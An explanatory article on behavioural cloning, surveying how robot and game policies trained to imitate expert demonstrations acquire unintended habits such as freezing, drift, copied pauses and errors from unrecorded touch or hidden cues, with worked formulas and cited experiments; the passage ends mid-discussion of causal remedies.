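# Unintended behaviours that policies acquire by imitating expert demonstrations

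## What is behavioural cloning, and when has a clone acquired a behaviour the expert did not show?

Behavioural cloning teaches a machine a skill from recordings of an expert performing it. The recordings pair the observations available at each moment, such as a camera image or a set of instrument readings, with the action the expert took. A learning program then fits a rule that predicts the action from the observation. The expert is usually a person but can be another program. Behavioural cloning is the simplest method of learning by imitation, since it needs no description of the task, no score to maximise and no further help from the expert once the recording ends.

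Behavioural cloning is also useful because skilled people often cannot say what they do. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes two students who had managed to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart and then spent about a week trying to write their technique as a computer program. None of their programs could complete the task. Later, one of the students gave recordings of his own performance to a learning program, which produced several working controllers.

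Such training produces a policy, which maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy produced by behavioural cloning is called a clone, and each recorded sequence of observations and expert actions is a demonstration. A rollout is a run in which the clone chooses the actions and faces their consequences. The horizon is the number of steps in the task, which some authors write as T and others as H.

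### The training objective

Take N recorded pairs, each an observation oᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, and a policy π with adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, for instance). If the actions come from a short list, such as left, right and straight on, the policy gives each a probability, and training looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ)

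Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that pair, while one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

If the actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or the force on a joint, the policy can output the number itself, and training shrinks the average squared distance from the expert's number:

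minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising squared error if the expert's actions are assumed to follow a normal distribution with fixed variance around the policy's output. This assumption is poor when the expert has two good options, because the clone may then produce their average, a fault known as mode averaging.

Neither formula contains a term for the task itself, so a pilot's clone is scored on whether it moves the stick as the pilot did, not on whether it lands the aircraft. Both formulas also treat the recording as a set of separate pairs, so shuffling the pairs doesn't change the sum. Bratko noted that the usual defence of ignoring their order is a formal one, that the state of the controlled system fully determines the right action. He thought this debatable, because a human operator's decisions almost always depend on what happened earlier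 too.

### Outputs that determine later inputs

Training a clone is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train a program to read handwritten digits. But when the clone is used, its actions affect its later inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, its next image comes from slightly further left, and it has to choose its next action there. A digit reader that mistakes a 7 for a 1 still receives the same next digit. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robotics around this loop, in which a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations it will have for later decisions.

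A clone can therefore have a low training error but a high execution error. Training error is how far the clone's actions differ from the expert's in situations the expert visited. Execution error is how much worse the clone does than the expert in rollouts, or J(clone) − J(expert), where J is the expected total cost over all steps of the task. Training minimises only the training error. Testing on held-out demonstrations, the usual safeguard in supervised learning, does not measure execution error, because those demonstrations also cover only situations the expert visited.

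Distribution shift is the mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the clone meets when it acts. It matters most when one mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely or larger, which is called compounding error. Theorems address how fast this error grows with the horizon.

### ALVINN and the missing view from the verge

This problem arose with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early neural network that drove a real vehicle, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version without a human teacher, using 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

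Those artificial scenes showed the road from a wide variety of positions, including off the centre line. Pomerleau already saw that a human teacher would not supply such views. He warned that a network that learned from real driving would need examples of how to return to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a network that learned to steer a van in under five minutes by watching a person drive. Pomerleau had foreseen a difficulty with this method. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from the verge, and the network gets no examples of steering back.

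In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains how he created the missing examples. Software shifted each camera image sideways in quarter-metre steps, seven to the left and seven to the right. It moved the near parts of the scene further than the distant parts to keep the perspective correct, and adjusted the driver's steering to allow for the displacement. Each image became fifteen training examples, the most extreme of them 1.75 metres off the driver's line.

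He also worried that a long straight stretch would give the network so many near-identical images that it would lose what it had learned about bends and always steer straight ahead. So the program kept a store of 200 scenes. Each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten scenes that the network already handled best and five picked at random. The random replacement was meant to stop the driver's momentary mistakes from accumulating. After about 50 rounds of training, during which a person drove at about four miles an hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles an hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen in training.

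Pomerleau reports no drive without the shifted images, so the case for their contribution rests more on his argument, which is a good one, than on a measurement. ALVINN learned to return the van to the centre from calculated steering that the driver never performed. Pomerleau intended this, so a behaviour the expert did not show is not necessarily a fault.

### Cloning human operators

The name "behavioural cloning" came from a different group, who mostly used decision trees (nested if-then tests) instead of neural networks. Bratko credits the phrase to Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, in 1993. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) dates the first demonstration to 1990, when Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie applied the method to pole balancing. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning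 of Skills*, Michie pointed back to 1969, when he and R. A. Chambers built a program that counted what a human did in each of a set of situations and then repeated the human's most frequent choice.

The group's most elaborate early experiment, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), turned logs of human flights in a simulator into an autopilot. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing, producing about 90,000 recorded control actions in total. The experimenters divided the plan into seven stages and used a program to build four decision trees for each stage, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. One pilot's take-off rule was little more than to pull back hard on the stick, once the plane was moving, until the nose rose past four degrees.

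In the flight simulator experiments, the experimenters partly had to guess what the pilot had been responding to. People take at least a second to react to a sudden event in the air, and often act in anticipation of one. The experimenters therefore matched each action with the state of the simulator some time earlier, though Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, concede that nobody can know the true stimulus. The experimenters also built a separate autopilot for each of the three pilots, because they flew the same plan in different ways. For example, a pilot can hold altitude by adjusting the throttle or by making constant small movements of the elevators.

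The clones could fly, but they were brittle. Bain and Sammut write that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. Sammut reports that rules cloned from people operating a simulated container crane also could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions, or with disturbances during the task. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) list a lack of robustness among the results of the 1992 flight work and a 1994 follow-up. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, treat brittleness as a common result of mapping states directly to actions.

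Sammut's explanation is the same problem that ALVINN had. In calm air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading need do nothing more, so the log contains too few examples of how to return to them. Arentz later added random turbulence to the simulator while the pilots were flying, which forced them to make corrections, and the resulting clones coped with varied conditions. The flight clones chose among discrete settings, the crane clones output numbers, and ALVINN was a neural network. Since three such different learners had the same problem, the recordings seem a more likely cause than the learning methods.

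Some clones of the period succeeded at their task but did not behave like their experts. One successful pole balancer in Bratko could push the cart left or right with a fixed force, like the human it imitated. The human typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone changed direction almost as often as the simulator allowed, at about five times the human's rate. The clone's individual pushes were common in the demonstrations, but its rapid alternation never appeared there. Checking one action at a time can miss such behaviour, so finding it requires watching rollouts and comparing whole sequences of actions with the recordings.

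Michie describes a clone that scored badly because it balanced a pole more steadily than the people it imitated. They were playing a version of the pole-balancing game scored mainly by the number of times the cart crossed the middle of the track. The clone copied their habit of staying near the middle, but it made fewer of the errors whose correction would have carried the cart across. Michie remarks that nobody had told the clone it had any aim besides mimicry.

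### Where unintended sub-behaviours come from

An unintended sub-behaviour is something a clone does repeatedly that its trainers did not want. It may be inherited from the expert, or it may be new, meaning that no demonstration shows it. Bratko's clone balanced the pole despite its rapid switching, but the switching was a defect because Bratko wanted an account of the human's skill. It could also be a defect in a real machine, where every reversal strains a motor.

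Sorting these behaviours by cause is more useful than sorting them by appearance, because a stalled robot looks much the same whatever the cause. There are five main causes.

- Incidental habits copied from the record: someone who learns to cook by copying a relative also learns to tap the spoon twice on the pan, and a clone can likewise pick up an expert's pauses, sometimes to the point of freezing.
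- Gaps left by unobserved feedback, meaning signals the expert used but the clone does not receive: a person who copies a cook from a silent video cannot tell that she turned the heat down because of the sizzle.
- Reliance on the wrong cue: a new waiter notices that his colleague has a pen in her hand whenever she brings a bill, and starts bringing bills whenever he finds himself holding a pen.
- Drift through compounding error: a walker with written directions misses one turning, and every later instruction then refers to a street he is not on.
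- Averages of valid actions: half the people on a pavement pass a lamp post on the left and half on the right, and the average of their paths runs into the post.

The origins can act together. Suppose that drivers in a set of recordings pull over when they hear a siren, but the recordings have no sound. The clone cannot learn the real reason for stopping. If parked cars tended to be visible when the drivers stopped, it can still lower its training error by learning to brake for parked cars. In a rollout, it then halts in the middle of a clear lane beside a row of them. No driver in the recordings stopped in that position, so the recordings don't show how to set off again from it. The missing sound, the misleading cue and the unfamiliar position all contribute to the failure. Adding only a demonstration of setting off again would not stop the car from braking for parked cars.

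## Which habits pass from the recorded actions into the clone?

Both training formulas add up one equally weighted term per recorded pair. A driver's swerve around a cyclist counts as much as the small swerve she made while reaching for her coffee. The recording doesn't mark which actions served the task, so training pushes the clone to predict all of them.

An action that does nothing for the task can still disappear in training if it happens irregularly. Suppose that the expert's recorded action in some situation is

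a = a* + b + ε

Each recorded action is a* + b + ε, where a* is the action the task calls for, b is a habit the expert shows every time in that situation, and ε is a slip that varies between occasions and averages zero. Squared error is smallest when the clone outputs the average recorded action for the situation. With more recordings, the slips cancel out and this average approaches a* + b. If a driver's hands wobble by about 2 degrees, averaging 100 recordings of the same situation cuts the wobble's effect to about 0.2 degrees. But if she also always holds the wheel 1 degree too far left, the clone will too, however many drives she records.

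When the expert chooses from a list of actions, the clone learns how often the expert picks each one. If the expert presses the wrong button 5% of the time, the clone gives that button a probability of 5%. A clone that samples from its probabilities repeats the mistake at the same rate, while one that always takes the most likely action avoids it, provided the right button was the expert's most common choice. This assumes that the learner fits the general pattern. A flexible network trained on few recordings can also memorise individual mistakes.

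### Clones that outperform their experts

Donald Michie and his colleagues noticed early on that a clone could perform more smoothly than the person it copied, and called this the clean-up effect. Michie's unusually steady pole balancer is one example. The usual explanation is that decision-tree programs cut off branches that account for only a few examples, which also removes rare, inconsistent actions.

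*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in chess. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the next move in games between players below a fixed skill rating. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the move they predicted as most likely. The researchers explain this as a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position can be good even if no single player reliably finds good moves. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them in this way, which the researchers attribute to less variety in those games.

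A majority vote helps only if the majority is right. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) tested BCND, an earlier method that shifts a clone towards the most common recorded action. BCND did well when a simulated teacher usually took the best action and occasionally took a random one. When the teacher added some error to every action, BCND did worse than the method Sagheb and Losey proposed. The 1990s and 2024 results are therefore good evidence that cloning can remove independent mistakes, but not that it can remove mistakes most experts share.

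### Detours that many people take

People teaching a robot make some of the same mistakes. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied 40 passers-by in a university building who used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour its contents over ice cream. Each person practised for up to three minutes and then gave one demonstration, and 33 completed the task. Two robotics researchers labelled the detours in each recording, looking for aimless exploration, mistakes, back-and-forth alignment with a target, and pauses of at least a second. A third researcher checked their labels.

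Such detours took up about 48% of the recorded time and averaged 14 per person. The figures include some useful movements, because the researchers counted a movement as alignment only if it brought the arm closer to its target.

Fang and colleagues argue that the detours are systematic, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 59% of mistakes came within four seconds of a change from one phase of the task to the next. A demonstration lasted about 84 seconds and had six such changes. Four seconds on either side of each adds up to 48 seconds, so chance alone could produce a similar figure. The clearest shared habit is in how people used the controller. In 75% of the time steps in which the robot moved, they were moving it in only one direction or rotating it about only one axis. If most people move the arm sideways and then down, a clone that copies the most common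 action at each point will do the same and take the longer path. Fang and colleagues did not train a clone, so this last point is an inference.

Generating many demonstrations from one recording can also spread a person's accidental movements through the whole data set. *MoMaGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating 1,000 simulated demonstrations from a single human one. Two of the methods replayed the human's route across the room unchanged. Clones trained on that data did poorly at moving a cup from a countertop to a sink, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the long, uneven route. This is plausible, but their own method also kept the cup in the camera's view more of the time. Without its visibility rules, the success rate of the clone trained on its data fell from 40% to 5% or less, so the route may explain only part of the difference.

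### Why a copied pause can last forever

Pauses are a special case because a clone can turn a short, harmless one into a complete failure. Suppose an expert keeps a robot still for 100 identical frames, then moves off. The recording has 101 pairs with the same observation, 100 where the action is to stay and one where it is to go. A memoryless clone, which uses only the current frame, cannot tell the first of these frames from the last.

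If the clone samples its actions, it moves off with probability 1/101 at each step. Its pauses last 100 steps on average, like the expert's, but their length is random. About half end within 70 steps. The chance that a pause exceeds 300 steps is (100/101)³⁰⁰, or about 5%, although the expert never paused for that long.

If the clone always picks the most likely action, the robot never moves. Staying is 100 times as likely as moving, and staying leaves the observation unchanged, so the robot stays again.

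If the clone outputs a number and is trained on squared error, it outputs the average of 100 zeros and one real movement, which is 1/101 of the expert's speed. An arm that should start moving at 10 centimetres per second instead moves at about a millimetre per second, until the view has changed enough for the clone to respond differently.

Recording more demonstrations with the same pause doesn't help, because the ratio of staying to going remains 100 to 1. A clone with memory could count the frames, but memory also makes it easier for the clone to repeat its previous action.

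### An arm that would not start

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran into this problem with a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and placing it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four widely used kinds of policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of these demonstrations, and scored 1,340 attempts of up to 30 seconds each.

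The operator typically stayed still for the first 2.8 seconds of each demonstration, or about 84 frames at 30 frames per second. After training on these recordings, Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions step by step, failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. The commanded positions also stayed close to the starting pose, so the arm was following its instructions. Cowling then cut the still opening from every demonstration, which removed 17.4% of all frames, and trained the policy again. The retrained policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts, nine of them with the smallest training set, which had 12 demonstrations. It succeeded in 49 of 150 attempts, up from 3 of 110.

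The other policies were trained only on the uncut recordings. ACT is a network trained from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are larger models pretrained on data from many robots. All four predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, from each observation.

| Policy | Opening pause | Actions predicted at once | Attempts that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | kept | 48 | 106 of 110 |
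| Diffusion Policy | removed | 48 | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | kept | 50 | 94 of 200 |
| π0.5 | kept | 50 | 0 of 310 |
| ACT | kept | 100 | 0 of 300 |

The comparison is imperfect because Cowling tested the two versions of Diffusion Policy on different days and did not always use the same random seeds. To check that the robot itself had not changed, he retrained one model on the uncut recordings and tested it alongside the new ones. That model failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts, but two others retrained on uncut recordings with a slightly different training procedure failed in only 8 of 20. The pause therefore makes freezing much more likely but does not guarantee it.

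SmolVLA's results also depended on chance in training. Four versions trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 out of 10 attempts. With 50 or more demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 35% to 53% of all attempts but in about two-thirds of those it started, so the overall rate understates how well it handled the ball.

Cowling partly explains this by the number of actions each policy predicts at once. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the pause at the start of most demonstrations, so their entire training target at that point is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so its target usually includes the first movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze.

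The number of still frames in the recordings doesn't explain so complete a freeze either. Diffusion Policy carried out 24 actions between observations. If it couldn't tell the 84 still frames apart and sampled faithfully from the recordings, each sequence would have had roughly a 2 in 7 chance of setting off. Over the 37 or so sequences in a 30-second attempt, it would almost certainly have moved. Something else must have made staying still more likely than in the recordings. The lighting probably contributed, since Cowling tested in dimmer light than he recorded in, and five of the frozen models started in 16 of 50 attempts in bright light but only 2 of 50 in dim light. Another possibility is that the arm twitched slightly in the frames just before departure, and the clone learned to wait for that twitch, even though the arm wouldn't twitch unless the clone moved it.

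### Freezing in the middle of a task

Pauses can occur in the middle of a recording as well as at the start, where they are easy to cut. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a glass on a rack. They counted the robot as idling if its joints barely moved for a set time. For their main policy, 84.9% of failed attempts contained idling. That policy was trained to minimise absolute error rather than squared error, and the best single prediction under absolute error is the median. In the example of the 100 still frames, the median action is zero, so a clone trained this way would stay still rather than creep.

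Chen and colleagues found that the robot repeated nearly the same small action while it stood still. Its action samples varied about six times less when it was idling than when it was moving, so it wasn't standing still because it kept switching between different actions.

They also tried removing the small movements from the demonstrations and having the robot carry out 40 actions at a time before looking again. The share of failures that involved idling fell to 3.5%, but the robot often completed fewer tasks. They attribute this to people slowing down where a task needs precision, such as just before grasping a glass, so removing the small movements also removes the careful ones. Cowling's operator did not need to be precise before starting, which may be why Cowling's cut did no such harm.

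As an alternative, Chen and colleagues nudged an idling robot back towards its starting pose and then let it continue. This raised the success rate in simulation by an average of 4.4 percentage points, with no further training. The gain is modest, given that idling appeared in 84.9% of failures. Many of those robots had probably made another mistake first, such as knocking an object out of reach, and then had nothing useful to do.

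Freezing is also not always an inherited habit. The same researchers tested a robot hand that had to plug in a connector. Its policy had learned from a million simulated demonstrations by another program, none of which contained pauses, yet it idled in 90% of its failures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real camera images differed from the simulated ones, or that the policy could not distinguish nearly identical positions. Trimming the recordings could not have helped, but the nudges raised full insertions by 15 to 35 percentage points.

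### The operator's pace

A clone can learn to move slowly even if the operator never stops. Moving a robot arm by remote control is slower than moving a gripper by hand, and novices hesitate more than experienced operators. A clone trained to predict the arm's position one frame ahead learns the operator's pace along with the route.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, separated the route from its timing. They measured progress by the distance s that the arm and gripper had travelled, which doesn't increase during a pause. A second network, trained partly on recordings of people moving a gripper by hand, predicted how fast such a person would move at each point of the route. The new time at which the robot should reach point s is then

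t(s) = ∫₀ˢ ds′ / v(s′)

where v is the predicted speed. Pauses take up no time on this new clock, and the route stays the same. After training on demonstrations retimed in this way, a real robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as often as before.

Keeping only the fastest demonstrations worked much less well. Moon and colleagues selected the fastest recordings from a large public collection. These recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the collection overall, but the resulting policy ran only 1.07 times faster. In the cup task, a policy trained on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30 trials.

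Part of the improvement comes from the controller, the software that moves the robot. Moon and colleagues wrote one that follows the predicted pace but slows down wherever the motors reach their limits. With it, even a policy trained on the original timing folded a towel in 97% of trials, compared with 13% with the standard controller. Removing every pause could cause problems in tasks that require waiting, such as holding a cup under a tap until it is full.

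### Did AlphaStar inherit useless clicks?

Human players of the strategy game StarCraft II often repeat commands that have no effect, a habit known as spam clicking. DeepMind's AlphaStar program, which beat two professional players in December 2018, first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2019, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had inherited spam clicking and could not unlearn it. He suspected that DeepMind had set a loose limit on AlphaStar's speed because a strict one would have left it with too few useful actions. In his account, the loose limit also let AlphaStar play superhumanly fast in battles.

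One reply was that DeepMind could easily have got rid of spam clicks, either by deleting the recorded clicks that changed nothing or by giving the program a tiny penalty for each click. This makes it less likely that the habit was beyond DeepMind's control, but it doesn't show that DeepMind took either step.

DeepMind's 2019 announcement of AlphaStar gives the program's average as 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 and 678 for the two professional players. DeepMind attributes the low figure partly to imitation, because the program began by copying human play. DeepMind's account therefore supports the idea that AlphaStar inherited something about its rate of play from people, but not that it inherited useless clicks. DeepMind later added that rapid-fire keys had inflated the 678 figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

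*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines the actions in the fastest bursts. In one game, the human player's peak came early and was mostly switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar's peaks came in combat, and Korzekwa found no spam clicking in them. He counted 14 times when it averaged over 400 actions per minute for five seconds of fighting.

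Korzekwa's analysis supports the complaint about superhuman speed but, at least for the peaks, is evidence against the explanation based on inherited clicks. Self-play could have removed a habit that the program had at first. Counting the useless clicks made by the version trained only to imitate people would settle whether it ever had the habit, but DeepMind's announcement doesn't include such a count. Pietikäinen's explanation is still an unconfirmed guess, though policies can acquire unintended habits through imitation.

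### When the learner can copy only the failures

A clone may be physically unable to do what the expert did. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers this case while examining the appealing idea that an AI which copies its user would never do anything the user wouldn't do. In his example, a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can imitate the collapse almost perfectly. Christiano argues that by many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

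In this thought experiment, suppose the robot fails deliberately in a fraction q of its trials and stacks slowly in the rest. The chance that it does the same thing as the person in a given trial is 0.05q, which is highest when q is 1. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is also lowest when q is 1. Measured from the robot to the person, it is about 3 if the robot always fails and infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does.

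Christiano also says that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it fails every time, but this depends on the measure. A judge who watches a single trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, can guess correctly whose it was 97.5% of the time for any q of 5% or more. By this measure, a robot that fails as often as the person is just as hard to identify as one that always fails.

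Ordinary behavioural cloning with squared error would probably avoid the trap altogether, because it compares individual movements rather than whole attempts. If the person moves at speed 1 and the robot can reach only 0.3, then when the recording shows a movement towards the pile, standing still has a squared error of 1, while moving the right way at full speed has an error of 0.49. The robot would do best to stack slowly, which is what its trainers want, because squared error treats a slow movement as close to a fast one. If the training data only labels movements "fast" or "slow", a near miss counts the same as any other error.

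The example therefore doesn't prove that clones will copy failures, but Christiano is still right that imitation by itself doesn't guarantee that a learner will only do what its expert would do. When the learner can't match the expert, its behaviour depends on how its designers score imperfect imitations. Moon and colleagues' controller, for example, kept to the route and gave up speed. Christiano suggests having the learner instead maximise either the outcomes the person seemed to want or a judge's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

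### Inferring what the teacher meant

Sagheb and Losey propose a way to pursue the teacher's intention using only the recordings. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that a recorded action is the intended action plus an error. It therefore lets the clone choose any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one. Write C for that set of nearby actions, π for the clone's probabilities and π̂ for the same probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 within C. The training loss is

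L = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′∈C −π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

where s is the situation and a the recorded action. The loss is low when the clone confidently picks some action inside the set, and it doesn't matter which. Since neural networks tend to give similar outputs in similar situations, the clone settles on a simple rule that passes close to most of the recordings. With Δ at zero, this is ordinary behavioural cloning. With Δ very large, any consistent rule will do, including one that ignores the teacher.

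Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 people in a driving task, a pole-balancing task and a car-racing game, and also used an existing set of robot recordings. On average, Counter-BC did better than ordinary cloning and three other alternatives. They report the same result for a real robot arm that learned air hockey from at most 160 seconds of play, some of it by people who missed the puck. Counter-BC took about five times as long to train as ordinary cloning, and could perform worse if Δ was too large. They recommend setting Δ between 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale where the largest action has size 1, with higher values for less skilled teachers.

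The method works best on scattered errors around a shared intention. A pause that every teacher makes at the start is a simple and consistent pattern, so the loss does not penalise it. The method also treats the actions a teacher might have meant as those numerically close to the recorded action. If the person moved at 1 and Christiano's robot moved at 0.3, the robot would be 0.7 away from the recorded action and outside the recommended range, even though the person would have wanted it to stack slowly.

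## What did the expert respond to that the recording leaves out?

Counter-BC looks for a teacher's intention among the actions close to the recorded one. This can't work if the reason for the action never reached the recording. Suppose that a technician plugs in a cable behind a desk while a camera on her wrist records the job. Four kinds of unobserved feedback can shape what she does:

- Senses that nobody recorded: she feels the plug catch on the rim of the socket and hears it click into place.
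- Private knowledge of the situation: a colleague has told her which of two identical sockets is live.
- Corrections faster than the recording: her fingers straighten the plug between one frame and the next.
- Rewards and practice: she bent the pins of her first few plugs and learned not to force them, but the recording shows only a gentle push.

Missing touch data is the easiest of these gaps to study, because researchers can switch off the touch sensor and count how many fewer tasks the imitating policy completes.

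### Clones with and without touch

In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm use a suction cup to pull a red can or box out of a cabinet. The shelf held 25 to 28 other objects, so the arm almost always had to push some aside, and an attempt failed if the arm pressed too hard for too long. The operator steered using a screen that showed the view from the arm's tip, a map of the contact forces and a warning that turned red as the force neared the limit, so the researchers knew which signals the operator had.

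The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations and trained four clones of the same design. One clone received both the touch readings from the arm's tip and an estimate of the total force on it, one received only the touch readings, one received only the force estimate, and one received neither. Each clone attempted the same 40 new arrangements. The clone with both signals succeeded 80% more often than the clone with neither. Either signal alone gave a clear improvement, largely because the arm was less likely to press too hard.

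Without force readings, the arm often stayed still while pressing hard on something. The clones that lacked one or both signals also tended to back away from objects that were not pressing on them, and some left the cabinet without the target. This would be expected if the clones had learned how often the operator backs away, but not when.

Touch matters even more for inserting a plug, where the gripper can hide the socket from the camera. *PACE* (2026) compares policies on five such tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A policy with cameras alone succeeded in 10% of attempts, and adding touch readings to the same policy raised this to 46%. A new design for using the touch readings reached 90.7%, so a clone can also fail to make full use of a signal it receives. In *ContactDP* (2026), success rates on three connectors were 40% to 70% with cameras alone, 87% to 93% with force readings added, and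 at least 95.8% with touch readings added as well.

*UniVTAC* (2026) describes failures in cloned policies that had no touch sensing. One often forced a USB plug in at the wrong angle until it jammed. Another pushed harder when a tube was out of line with its hole, which shifted the base or deformed the hole. This is probably because an expert pushes hard only after feeling the parts line up, and the camera images look much the same before and after they do.

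Sound can provide some of the missing information. In *Tactile Beyond Pixels* (2025), a policy that received touch images, audio, motion and pressure inserted a plug in 90% of attempts, six times the rate of a policy with only an external camera. Touch images helped more than audio and motion did.

Adding a sensor doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *OpenTac* (2026), sensors that measured sideways forces as well as pressure raised the success rate at plug insertion from 54% to 70%, while sensors that measured only pressure did not raise it. With 50 attempts per policy, chance could explain part of the difference.

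In *TacO*, Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) had a robot lift cans that looked identical but were either empty or weighted with marbles. Across six types of touch sensor, their clones succeeded in 83 of 120 attempts without touch and 94 of 120 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With one sensor, the clone did slightly worse with touch than without. Touch may have added little because a grip firm enough for the heavy can also lifts the light one. A hidden variable does more harm when its values call for different actions.

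A recording can also leave out part of the action. Fingertips resting on a nut may be in the same place as fingertips gripping it hard enough to turn it, so a clone that copies only positions can learn to touch the nut without turning it. *DexForce* (2025) added the measured contact forces to the recorded actions. Clones trained on these actions succeeded in 76% of attempts on average across six tasks, including unscrewing a nut.

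### Fast corrections and past practice

Brouwer and colleagues' system took ten readings a second and carried out eight actions before using new readings, so it could take 0.8 seconds to react. They chose the force limits with this delay in mind and found that their operator needed the extra time too. A person who catches a slipping glass has to react much faster.

Recording too few frames per second can create a movement the expert never made. If a technician wiggles a plug eight times a second and the camera takes ten frames a second, the frames look exactly like those of a plug wiggling twice a second. A clone trained on them would learn the slow wiggle, which may not free the plug.

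Recordings usually leave out the rewards that shaped a skill, too. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) prove that without a record of the reward, no number of demonstrations can determine in general how well a new policy would do. This matters only when the clone can't copy the expert perfectly, because its training then doesn't distinguish deviations that lower the reward from ones that don't. Michie's pole balancer, for example, was steadier than its teachers but scored worse.

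### What a clone learns when the reason is hidden

Let o be what the clone observes, u a variable that only the expert observes, and π_E the expert's policy. With enough recordings, maximum likelihood training produces the clone

π(a | o) = Σᵤ p(u | o) π_E(a | o, u)

If the expert responds to a variable u that the recording leaves out, the clone learns a mixture of what the expert would do under each value of u, weighted by how likely that value is given the observation. Situations with different values of u can produce the same recorded observation, so more demonstrations bring the clone closer to this mixture rather than to the expert's behaviour.

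Suppose an expert knows which of two similar keys fits a door, and each key is equally likely to be the right one. The expert always picks correctly, but a clone that can't tell which key fits picks each one half the time regardless of the lock, so it is wrong in half of its attempts. It still uses each key as often as the expert does, and no other policy with the same observations would have a lower training loss.

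A clone that samples its actions doesn't get the full benefit of a partial clue. If a worn label identifies the right one of two keys 80% of the time, a clone that samples from the mixture of expert actions follows the label 80% of the time. It therefore picks the right key in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of attempts. A clone that always takes the most likely action would get 80%, because it would always follow the label.

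### The wrong key in the lock

In every demonstration, the expert picks the right key, turns it and pushes the door open. When the clone picks the wrong key, it pushes the locked door anyway, because in every recording a push follows once a key is in the lock. The expert never needed a second try, so the clone has no example of taking the key out and trying the other one.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error self-delusion. They illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Anyone who watches the expert choose a box can infer where the prize is. A clone chooses at random but makes the same inference from its own choice, so it predicts a prize whichever box it opens.

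Their remedy comes from causal inference, which distinguishes observing an action from intervening to set it. Write r for the result of the action. Someone who watches the expert should update the probability of u by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(u | a, r) ∝ P(u) P(a | u) P(r | u, a)

The factor P(a | u) is the evidence contained in the expert's choice. The clone's own choice contains no such evidence, because it did not depend on u. The clone should therefore treat its action as an intervention, written do(a), and drop that factor:

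P(u | do(a), r) ∝ P(u) P(r | u, a)

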